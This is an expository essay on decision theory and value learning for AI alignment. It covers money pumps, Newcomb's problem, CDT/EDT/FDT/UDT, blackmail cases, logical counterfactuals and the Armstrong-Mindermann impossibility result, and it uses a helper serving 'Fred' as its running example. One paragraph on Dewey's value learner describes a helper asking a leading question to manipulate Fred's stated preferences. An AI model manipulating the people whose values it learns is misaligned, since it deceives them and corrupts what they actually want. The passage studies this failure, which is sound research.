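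## Is there an agreed rule for choosing actions?

Even if the helper had good probabilities for what Fred would want after thirty years of study, it would still have to decide what to do. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must follow this rule, and those who accept it disagree about how to calculate an action's expected utility.

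### What a money pump proves

One common argument for the rule uses money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and accepts a dealer's offers to swap A for C, and then C for B. The dealer then offers A back in exchange for B and one dollar, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B. It now has A again but one dollar less, and it loses another dollar each time the trades are repeated.

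Gustafsson (2022) describes this pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* and finds compelling pumps against agents that violate Completeness, Transitivity or Independence. Continuity is harder to defend this way. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether one in ten or one in a billion. This looks strange, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it isn't sure to lose.

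The argument for Completeness is more controversial. Suppose Fred can't say whether he would rather be a painter or a doctor. The two lives aren't equal to him, because an extra $100 a year for the painter wouldn't make him prefer painting. He starts as a painter with the extra $100. He is willing to switch to being a doctor, and then to being a painter without the $100, so he ends up with something he likes less than what he had.

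In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that someone like Fred can easily avoid this by refusing any option worse than one he has already turned down. Fred can still become a doctor, but after that he won't take the painter's job without the $100, because he gave up the same job with the $100. Nobody can pump him, even though his preferences are still incomplete.

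Thornley found no theorem to support a common claim in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show every agent will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes the four conditions and has nothing to do with money pumps. Thornley accepts a weaker claim about agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

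A drawback of his solution is that two people with the same tastes and the same options may have to choose differently because one of them once turned down a better job. Anyone who thinks only the future should matter to a choice will find this odd.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), responds to a different complaint, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. They consider an agent that moves between states in a world without chance, where only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent can walk to any room each hour but always stays where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if no other room is better. Since the agent stays in whichever room it starts in, its behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. If the agent could also get value from each move, we could explain any behaviour by saying that it values whatever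 it does.

Wentworth and Lorell say the main limitation of their theorem is that it includes no uncertainty, so it can't show that an agent needs probabilities. The theorem also doesn't refute Thornley. An agent that stays where it is because it can't compare the rooms would never end up in a room it considers worse than one it passed up.

This dispute affects what the helper does if Fred's preferences are still incomplete after thirty years of study. A helper with an ordinary utility function has to treat the two careers as exactly equal or rank one above the other. If it treats them as equal, a dollar would be enough to make it steer Fred into medicine. A helper that follows Thornley's rule could leave the careers unranked, as Fred does.

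### Newcomb's problem

People who all maximise expected utility can still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the closed box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time guessed what she would do, and put the million in the closed box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone.

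If the player uses *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she considers what each choice would be evidence for. Taking only the closed box would be strong evidence that it contains the million:

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes only the closed box. If she uses *causal decision theory* (CDT), she considers only what her choice would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and she can't change that now. Let p be the probability that it is there:

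closed box only: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she takes both, and she usually finds that the closed box is empty.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The predictor worked out what this procedure would do, so if the output were different, the prediction would probably have been different. The calculation is therefore the same as for EDT, and the player takes only the closed box. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009, also leads her to take one box, but it evaluates a whole policy at once, using the probabilities she had before she observed anything.

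| Theory | What can differ between the options | What the agent holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Anything the act is evidence for | What it has already observed |
| Causal | Only what the act causes | Everything else, including past predictions |
| Functional | Anything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, including other people's predictions of it | Everything that doesn't depend on this output |
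| Updateless | The same as for functional, but for a whole policy | Its prior, without the observations it has made since |

Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 39 per cent of those who answered the question favoured taking both boxes and about 31 per cent favoured taking one. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

The simplest argument for taking both boxes, as Wolfgang Schwarz puts it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that another available act would leave you better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. Ahmed and Adam Elga have raised another problem for CDT in worlds with deterministic laws, and Fusco (2023) defends CDT against it.

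### How each theory can lose money

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that neither EDT nor CDT is good enough for a powerful AI. Their objection to EDT involves an AI that invests in the stock market and believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the AI's source code and can perfectly predict what it will do. He finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains all of this.

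An AI that uses EDT pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Since this AI would pay, it receives the letter 99.6 per cent of the time, and its average loss, including real scandals, is about $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse receives the letter only when there is a scandal, and its average loss is $0.6 million.

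An AI that uses CDT would refuse to pay for the letter, but it would do badly against copies of itself. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The AI assigns some probability p to its copy cooperating and assumes its own choice doesn't affect p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

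Cooperating can be better even if the other player isn't an exact copy of the AI. If the other player makes the same choice as the AI 80 per cent of the time, and the AI takes this into account, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better whenever the two choices match more than 75 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI's programmers might be able to predict it with 90 per cent accuracy, so the AI could easily face this kind of situation with them.

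CDT also makes an agent easy to blackmail. Suppose a researcher with the AI's source code can release a virus that will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an AI that uses CDT pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus, which he would not have done if the AI were sure to refuse.

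Soares and Fallenstein show that an intelligent agent using CDT would only partly fix its decision theory, even if it noticed the problem. If it knew that someone was about to copy it and make it play against the copy, it would reprogram itself to cooperate, because this would cause both copies to cooperate and get 2. But if the blackmailer has already copied its source code, the agent thinks its present choice can't affect what that copy does. If the copy would lead the blackmailer to expect payment, the virus will come whether or not the agent changes itself, and an agent committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent that was certain of this would pay $49 million to avoid committing itself to refuse, even though that commitment would have protected it if made before the code was copied.

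So designers can't start with CDT and rely on the agent to find a better decision theory. The agent judges each new theory by its current one, much as an agent with the universal prior uses it to judge every other prior.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT and CDT both normally tell an agent to update on what it has observed before choosing. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* is a case where this conflicts with the best plan the agent could have made. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid him $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

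1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates now gives heads a probability of 0, so paying simply costs $100, and it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have paid up to $4,950 for a way to force itself to pay.

An updateless agent pays. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, this is because the agent's decision affects both the world where the coin lands heads and the world where it lands tails, and the two have equal weight. Learning that it is in the tails world doesn't change those weights.

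An updateless agent still uses evidence. In the example of Fred's boxes, its best policy is "hand over B if the detector beeps over B, and A if it doesn't". An agent that updates does the same. The two approaches differ only when the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, as the $10,000 after heads depends on what it would do after tails.

Soares and Fallenstein prefer the updateless approach because an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, but not vice versa. However, an updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior. If that prior was badly wrong, the agent will keep making sacrifices for worlds that it now has excellent reason to think are not real.

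A helper facing this choice would be paying with someone else's money. The $100 belongs to Fred, who would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. A helper that updates on the result keeps Fred's money, while an updateless one gives it away. Fred might approve of paying because it was a good bet, or he might object that nobody asked him whether he wanted to make it. We can't use decision theory to determine which, because his reaction depends on how much he cares about what would have happened to him if the coin had landed heads.

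### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on FDT for a philosophy journal, and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a man who has done something that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands a single payment of $1, and the man will never face a situation like this again. Under FDT, he should refuse to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

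Supporters of FDT often argue that agents who use it do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Of two people who have received the demand, the one who pays $1 does far better than the one who refuses and is ruined. If we compare whole lives, the person who would refuse may do better, because he will probably receive fewer demands. An engineer would have good reason to compare whole lives, but Schwarz points out that even then the answer depends on the environment, since someone might decide to punish every agent that uses FDT.

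He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man thinks his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a man who used CDT would have a much better life.

Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. Suppose two prisoners each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. A prisoner who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own will want to minimize the total. If the other stays silent, her silence makes the total 2 years instead of 10, and if the other confesses, the total is 10 either way, so silence is never worse for her than confessing. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer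 ruin to giving in will refuse blackmail even under CDT.

This may be a good way to design an agent whose goals the designer chooses. It is much less suitable for a value-extrapolating agent, whose utility function is supposed to come from people's extrapolated wishes. If Fred would not be proud on reflection, a helper with built-in pride will sometimes let him be ruined for the sake of something he doesn't care about.

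Part of this disagreement may arise because the theories address different questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT, and would be better named "commitment theory". On this view, FDT is about what kind of agent it is best to be, while CDT and EDT are about what to do now. Someone who builds an agent has to decide what kind of agent to build, but Fred, who has to live with what it does, may care more about what it should do now.

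### The five-and-ten problem

FDT and UDT both require an agent to work out what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. But a program's output is a mathematical fact. If the program outputs "take both boxes", supposing that it outputs "take one box" is like supposing that 7 is even. A theory of *logical counterfactuals* would give a rule for reasoning about such suppositions, but nobody has a satisfactory one.

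The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about how much money it will get from each choice, and then takes the note that the first such proof favours. Suppose it finds a proof of this statement:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true. The first half is obviously true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true.

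The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. According to Löb's theorem, whenever a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So the absurd statement has a proof, and an agent that happens to find it first will take the $5.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this problem. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. Here it starts with $10 and finds a proof that taking the $10 note leads to getting $10. It can't be misled by a proof that taking the $5 note leads to getting $10. Such a proof could exist only if the agent provably didn't take the $5 note, but the agent would take the $5 note if it found the proof, which is a contradiction.

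This version needs a halting oracle because it must determine whether a proof exists. It works only if the result of a policy can be proved, so it has trouble with random outcomes. It can also misjudge another program's options. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which is worth 1, but could have chosen "Medium", worth 2, or "High", worth 3. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so the statement "if it outputs Medium, the result is 3" can be proved. The algorithm might then pick "Medium" as the program's best option.

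Probabilities don't solve the problem. Even if the agent used logical induction to assign probabilities to unproved statements, it might become certain that it will take the $5. Calculating the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 note would then require dividing by zero. We could keep the agent slightly uncertain about its choice, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that this can also fail. If the agent would take the better option only after a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, then taking that option is evidence that the agent is damaged, and it might pay a lot to be reset.

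Another approach is to draw a diagram of what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and change the procedure's output in the diagram. But the agent would need to recognise its own procedure in the world, even if somebody had rewritten it in another programming language. It would also need to know how its output relates to the outputs of procedures that only resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it matters whether the other player's choice matches the agent's 70 or 80 per cent of the time.

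Schwarz had raised the same issue in his referee's report. In mathematics, any statement follows from a false one, so if the supposition works as it does in a proof by contradiction, an FDT agent can conclude that taking both boxes would lead to an empty box, a full box, or a box with a round square in it. If it doesn't, the agent's beliefs under the supposition may no longer obey the laws of probability. He also asked whether the procedure's outputs in other situations change too. If they do, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

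This doesn't affect every question about what Fred would want. To work out what Fred would choose if he knew the diamond was in box B, the helper changes the *input* to its model of Fred and runs the model. The helper needs logical counterfactuals when it supposes that a fixed procedure with a fixed input gives a different *output*. It has to do this to make its own decisions, but much of extrapolation doesn't require it.

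### What Dai finds puzzling about UDT

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) writes that he is no longer sure UDT, the theory he proposed, is even on the right track. He thinks its main contribution may be to have revealed problems that few people had noticed. He lists seven, including logical counterfactuals.

Another problem is that people seem to care about *themselves* in a way UDT can't represent. Suppose someone will copy Fred tonight, and one of the two Freds will wake up in pain. Tonight, Fred may not mind which one it is. Tomorrow, each Fred will want it to be the other. His values will have changed, although he will have learned only which Fred he is. UDT avoids this change by using a utility function that ranks whole worlds and stays the same whatever the agent observes. But that leaves out each Fred's wish that the other be the one in pain,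 which he may still have after thirty years of study. A helper can replace "me" in Fred's wishes with "Fred" only while there is one Fred.

Dai also mentions *commitment races*. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev that shows how one could start. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, they get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing. The agent does worse because it can predict the human. If both players understand this, each has a reason to commit before thinking about the other, and they may both write 9 and get nothing.

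Updatelessness is also harder to define when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. The agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, so it knows that an even digit was impossible. It isn't clear that the agent should pay $100 because of what would have happened if the digit had been even. But if it ignores everything it has learned by calculation, it can't work out the effects of any policy. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* mentions a 2023 draft by Martín Soto that deals with this problem and describes an apparent metaphysical impossibility in one way of understanding it.

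Another puzzle on Dai's list concerns a population in which most agents use UDT, a few use CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose 90 per cent use UDT, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the UDT agents all switched to defecting, they would get only 1, so they have no reason to change, and neither do the CDT agents. One reply is that an agent benefits when others wrongly believe its choices will match theirs. This seems right, but it means that UDT agents don't always do best, even though their success was one of the main arguments for UDT.

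### When the sum has no value

All four theories assume that each option's expected utility is a definite number, but under the universal prior it may not be. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, with probabilities that don't shrink faster than every computable function. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected values converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that there are limits to how good or bad an outcome can be.

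The reason is that short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose the helper values each additional happy person equally, without limit. One hypothesis, 200 bits long, implies that if it hands over box A, there will eventually be 10^(10^100) happy people. The hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−200), or about 10^(−60), so it contributes

10^(−60) × 10^(10^100) = 10^(10^100 − 60)

to the expected utility of box A. The low probability makes almost no difference. A slightly longer program can describe a far larger number, so the terms get bigger and bigger. Other hypotheses imply equally large numbers of miserable people, so the sum may not even settle on plus or minus infinity. The same is true of box B. The helper can't compare the boxes, even though the detector has just beeped over B.

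The coin game with doubling prizes had a similar problem, which Daniel Bernoulli solved in 1738 by taking the logarithm of the prize. But his solution doesn't work if the prizes grow faster. If the prize for ending on toss n is 2^(2ⁿ) ducats, its base-2 logarithm is 2ⁿ, and each possible ending again adds 1 to the average. Only a limit on utility solves the problem for every series of prizes.

The tools fail here when combined, although each seems acceptable alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded utilities because its lotteries have finitely many prizes. The universal prior works well for prediction, where the size of an error is limited. AIXI avoids the problem because Hutter caps its rewards. Savage's full set of axioms already requires bounded utility.

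Designers could also put a limit on the helper's utility function, but that changes what it values. For example, they could make the first 10 billion happy lives worth 0.5, the next 10 billion worth 0.25, and keep halving the value of each further group. After 100 billion lives, another 10 billion would add less than 0.0005. Someone who believes that every life matters equally would say this misrepresents her values. If people still believed in that equality after long reflection, a value-extrapolating agent that used the universal prior would have to depart either from their wishes or from the rule of maximising expected utility.

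In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter studied how to give AIXI more general goals by assigning a utility to its whole history instead of adding up rewards. But some hypotheses in the universal prior predict only the beginning of a history. Suppose a hypothesis leaves a probability of 0.2 unaccounted for after some point. If we treat this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, we can use the utility of the history up to then, say 0.6, which contributes 0.12 to the expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. Roughly speaking, the agent then assumes the worst possible continuation, and if that has a utility of 0.1, the contribution is only 0.02. An agent that works for Fred might therefore be more or less cautious depending on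 how its designers interpret the missing probability.

### Could people's extrapolated wishes settle the matter?

Most of these disputes don't affect which box the helper hands Fred. It gives him box B under any of the four theories, because nobody is predicting the helper and Fred's utilities are bounded. But suppose someone who has the helper's source code threatens to burn down Fred's house unless the helper hands over Fred's savings. A CDT helper pays if the savings are worth less to Fred than the house. An updateless helper may refuse, which would make the threat less likely, but if the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay, Fred loses his house. The choice of decision theory therefore matters for a value-extrapolating agent that will deal with governments, companies or other AI systems.

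Soares and Fallenstein suggest that, if nobody finds a satisfactory decision theory in time, the agent could work out which one people would have wanted if they had had longer to think. In effect, this would extend extrapolated volition to cover how the agent pursues people's goals as well as the goals themselves. They add that designers would first have to trust the agent to do this, and they aren't sure that current decision theory is good enough even for that.

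The agent would also need a reason to accept the answer. Suppose it starts with CDT and concludes that people would want it to refuse all blackmail, including blackmail by someone who already has its source code. By its own calculation, it can only lose money by adopting this policy, and it might pay $49 million to avoid adopting it. It will adopt the policy only if its utility function already gives enough weight to deciding as people would want.

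## Can the tools work out what people value from what they do and say?

Every decision theory above needs a utility function, and in the examples so far the helper already had one. The obvious proposal is to treat what Fred values as another unknown fact about the world. The helper would start with a prior over possible utility functions and update it by Bayes' rule as it watches what Fred does and hears what he says.

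### Utility functions as hypotheses

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave this idea a formula. He wanted an alternative to agents like AIXI, whose goal of maximising reward doesn't match human goals. A *value learner* calculates the value of an action as

Σ P(h | action) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

The outer sum runs over every history h that might follow, where a history is everything the agent does and observes from beginning to end. The inner sum runs over every candidate utility function U. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weights each possible future by how likely the action is to bring it about, and scores that future by the utility functions it would then believe in.

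Suppose the helper assigns a probability of 0.5 to Fred wanting the diamond and 0.5 to him wanting whichever box he asks for. Fred asks for box A, but the detector reading gives a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is in box B. Handing over A has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and handing over B has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the helper hands over A. Fred opens it, finds it empty and throws it away. If he would throw away an empty box nine times in ten when he wants the diamond and one time in ten when he wants the box he asked for, the helper now assigns a probability of 0.9 to him wanting the diamond. In the same situation again, A is worth 0.19 and B is worth 0.81, so the helper hands over B.

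This looks like ordinary Bayesian learning, and it works only because the helper knew how likely Fred was to throw the box away under each hypothesis. An engineer can measure the detector's error rate, but nobody can measure how often people with a given utility function throw boxes away, because nobody observes utility functions. Dewey claims only that value learners can learn an unknown utility function if their designers first tell them what counts as evidence about it.

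A bad rule for what counts as evidence also gives the helper a reason to manipulate Fred. Suppose he wants either a diamond or a pebble, with even odds. The helper can always find a pebble but has only a 20 per cent chance of finding a diamond. If it asks him plainly and acts on his answer, it expects a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It could instead ask a leading question that makes him answer "a pebble" whatever he wants. If its rule treats every answer as true, it then expects a utility of 1, so it asks the leading question. Dewey's formula allows both this rule and a better one, under which an answer that Fred would have given whatever he wanted is no evidence. With the better rule, the helper would expect only 0.5 from asking the leading question and fetching a pebble, so it would ask plainly.

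*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of value-learning agent have an incentive to influence what they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. But an agent without this incentive can still learn the wrong values.

### Are values like physical laws?

There is a case that people's values can be worked out from what they do and say. Suppose we met a cooperative, intelligent alien species whose values and biases were unlike ours. We would expect thousands of good researchers, studying the aliens for generations, to end up with a fair understanding of what the aliens want. This would be much like discovering the laws of physics. Solomonoff induction describes mathematically how to discover those laws, so perhaps a similar description exists for discovering values. The alternative seems to be that nobody can know the values of a mind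 unlike their own, which would make it hard to explain how people ever understand each other.

A failed prediction eventually shows a physicist that a law is wrong, but researchers could predict everything an alien will do and still be wrong about what it wants. The analogy also assumes that there is a single set of values to find. Fred's wishes may change over time, depend on which options he is offered, or conflict with his wishes about what to wish for.

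### A tea-lover, a tea-hater and a habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

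The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. So Fred's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that can produce π from some reward function is still possible.

Suppose that Fred always picks tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

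| Explanation | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational tea-hater | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Fixed habit | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

More data doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Each new observation is equally probable under all of them, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a case with unlimited data, including records of what a person would do if they were placed in any simulated world and given false memories of their life so far. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers this case too, because they assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

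Asking Fred doesn't help either, because his answers are also behaviour. If he hates tea and always does what is worst for him, he will tell the helper that he loves tea so that he gets more of it.

The ambiguities known from older work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, were milder. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, but this is harmless. Watching a person in enough different environments removes other ambiguities, but only if we can assume the person is perfectly rational.

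The possible damage is large. Suppose that under some reward function the best policy scores 10, the worst scores 0 and the helper's policy scores 7, which is 3 short of the best. If Fred's true reward function is the exact negative, the best possible score is 0 and the helper scores −7, which is 7 short. Whatever the helper does, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general form of this result, in which a helper that can't rule out any reward function also can't rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible one.

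### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that Ockham's razor doesn't rule out the tea-hater, even though he sounds absurd and most people would expect it to.

Suppose the shortest description of everything Fred would do takes a million bits. Any compatible pair contains this information, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. If the instruction to apply it takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,980 bits. But one can also build each of the three explanations from the policy. For the tea-lover, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the highest reward. If adding these to the policy takes another 50 bits, the pair is at most 70 bits longer than the shortest one possible. The same is true of the tea-hater and the habit.

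These three pairs are *degenerate*, because they fit Fred's behaviour without separating what he wants from how well he pursues it. If the helper believes in the general version of the tea-lover, it must conclude that Fred has never made a mistake, and that when he asked for box A he wanted it whether or not it was empty. To give people what they would want if they knew more, an agent must be able to recognise that some of their choices were mistakes.

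The intended explanation, with Fred's real wants and real biases, probably takes more bits. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much people will pay for things. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended explanation has to include the strength of every such bias in every situation. It also has to include answers to questions that people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in the same experiment disagree about which choice is rational.

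Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture. They prove that the degenerate pairs are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the intended one. If the shortest description of Fred's behaviour happens to use his real wants and biases, the degenerate pairs might be 50 bits longer, and the universal prior would favour the intended pair by about 10¹⁵ to 1. If the intended pair is instead 500 bits longer than the degenerate ones, its probability is close to zero. No observation can change these odds, so a difference of 50 or 100 bits between universal computers can also determine which pair is favoured. A designer could choose a computer on which the right pair is the shortest program, but would already have to know Fred's values to do so.

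In the pair with both signs reversed, Fred wants the opposite of what he really wants and does the opposite of what would get it. Showing that this pair is about as simple as the intended one requires no conjecture, because adding two minus signs to any pair takes very few bits. If it takes five bits, the intended pair is favoured by 32 to 1, which would be enough for the helper to act correctly if these were the only two candidates. But the intended pair may not be the one without the minus signs.

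Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. A penalty for long running times makes little difference, because the habit takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the tea-lover and the tea-hater, whose planners are trivial, and limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the habit. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still let one explain some of Fred's actions as habits and the rest as perfectly rational choices.

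### Assuming something about how Fred chooses

To get any further, the helper needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't justify. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, also called Boltzmann-rational. Such a person usually takes the better option but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake:

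probability of an action ∝ exp(β × reward)

Here β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person chooses. If Fred takes tea 88 per cent of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. So β times the difference in reward between tea and coffee is about 2. Because β can't be negative, the model rules out a Fred who hates tea. But the helper still can't tell a careful Fred with a mild preference from a careless Fred with a strong one.

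The assumption that people make only random mistakes fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Fred wants to take his medicine but forgets it nine evenings out of ten. A helper that relies on this assumption concludes that he prefers not to take it.

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a strong assumption that helps identify people's preferences. In Fred's case it gives the wrong answer. He asked for box A because he thought the diamond was there. If the helper assumes he knew the diamond was probably in box B, it has to conclude that he prefers the box without the diamond.

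Even if Fred is perfectly rational, his behaviour doesn't fully reveal what he values. If he boils the kettle and makes tea every afternoon, he may get a reward of 10 from drinking the tea, or 4 from boiling the kettle and 6 from drinking. Both explanations fit what he does. If the tea runs out, a helper that believes the second will keep boiling water for him. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the data. To rely on this, the helper would need to know that its own prediction is one of them.

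People also learn what they like as they go along. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer that watches someone learn. They first assume only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one, but it can't learn how good the other options are. They prove that every method of estimating the rewards fails for some learner of this kind. If Fred tries three teas and settles on Assam, the observer knows to buy Assam. When the shop runs out, it may not know whether he would prefer Darjeeling or peppermint.

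They get a better result by assuming that the learner's choices become Boltzmann-rational. Fred then still drinks the other teas occasionally, and how often he drinks each one shows how much he likes it. The method requires knowing β and fixing the total of the rewards. Several other guarantees for this kind of learner have been conjectured but not yet proved.

Researchers who study people in competition have also lowered their aims. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover a player's exact reward function from one fixed pair of strategies. Its method instead looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses, and assumes that some of the players are close to optimal. This may be good enough for predicting how they will play, but it is less useful for finding out what a player would want after thirty years of study, since many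 reward functions that match within the game could differ on everything else.

### Could human judgement supply the assumptions?

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. This makes their result less discouraging, because a designer doesn't have to invent the assumptions. Every human brain already contains some that work fairly well. The designer still has to find them and write them down, or get the agent to copy them.

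People's own accounts of what they want and when they are being irrational are the most direct evidence the helper could use, but they are unstable. The order of the questions in a survey can change how people describe their values. In one experiment, psychologists argued for one side of a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. To decide which of Fred's accounts to believe, the helper would need another assumption that it can't get from his behaviour.

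The helper could also look inside Fred's head. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in the game, and two different lines of reasoning could have led her to do so. She may want money, in which case she calculates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in because they are above 50 per cent. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, in which case she concludes from his confidence that he has the tens and stays in because her chances are below 50 per cent.

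This is a good reply to the theorem, which considers only what people do and not how they decide what to do. It works for Alice because the variables in her program have descriptive names like "board" and "cards". Neurons have no such names, so the helper would first have to work out which activity in Fred's brain represents tea and which represents wanting it.

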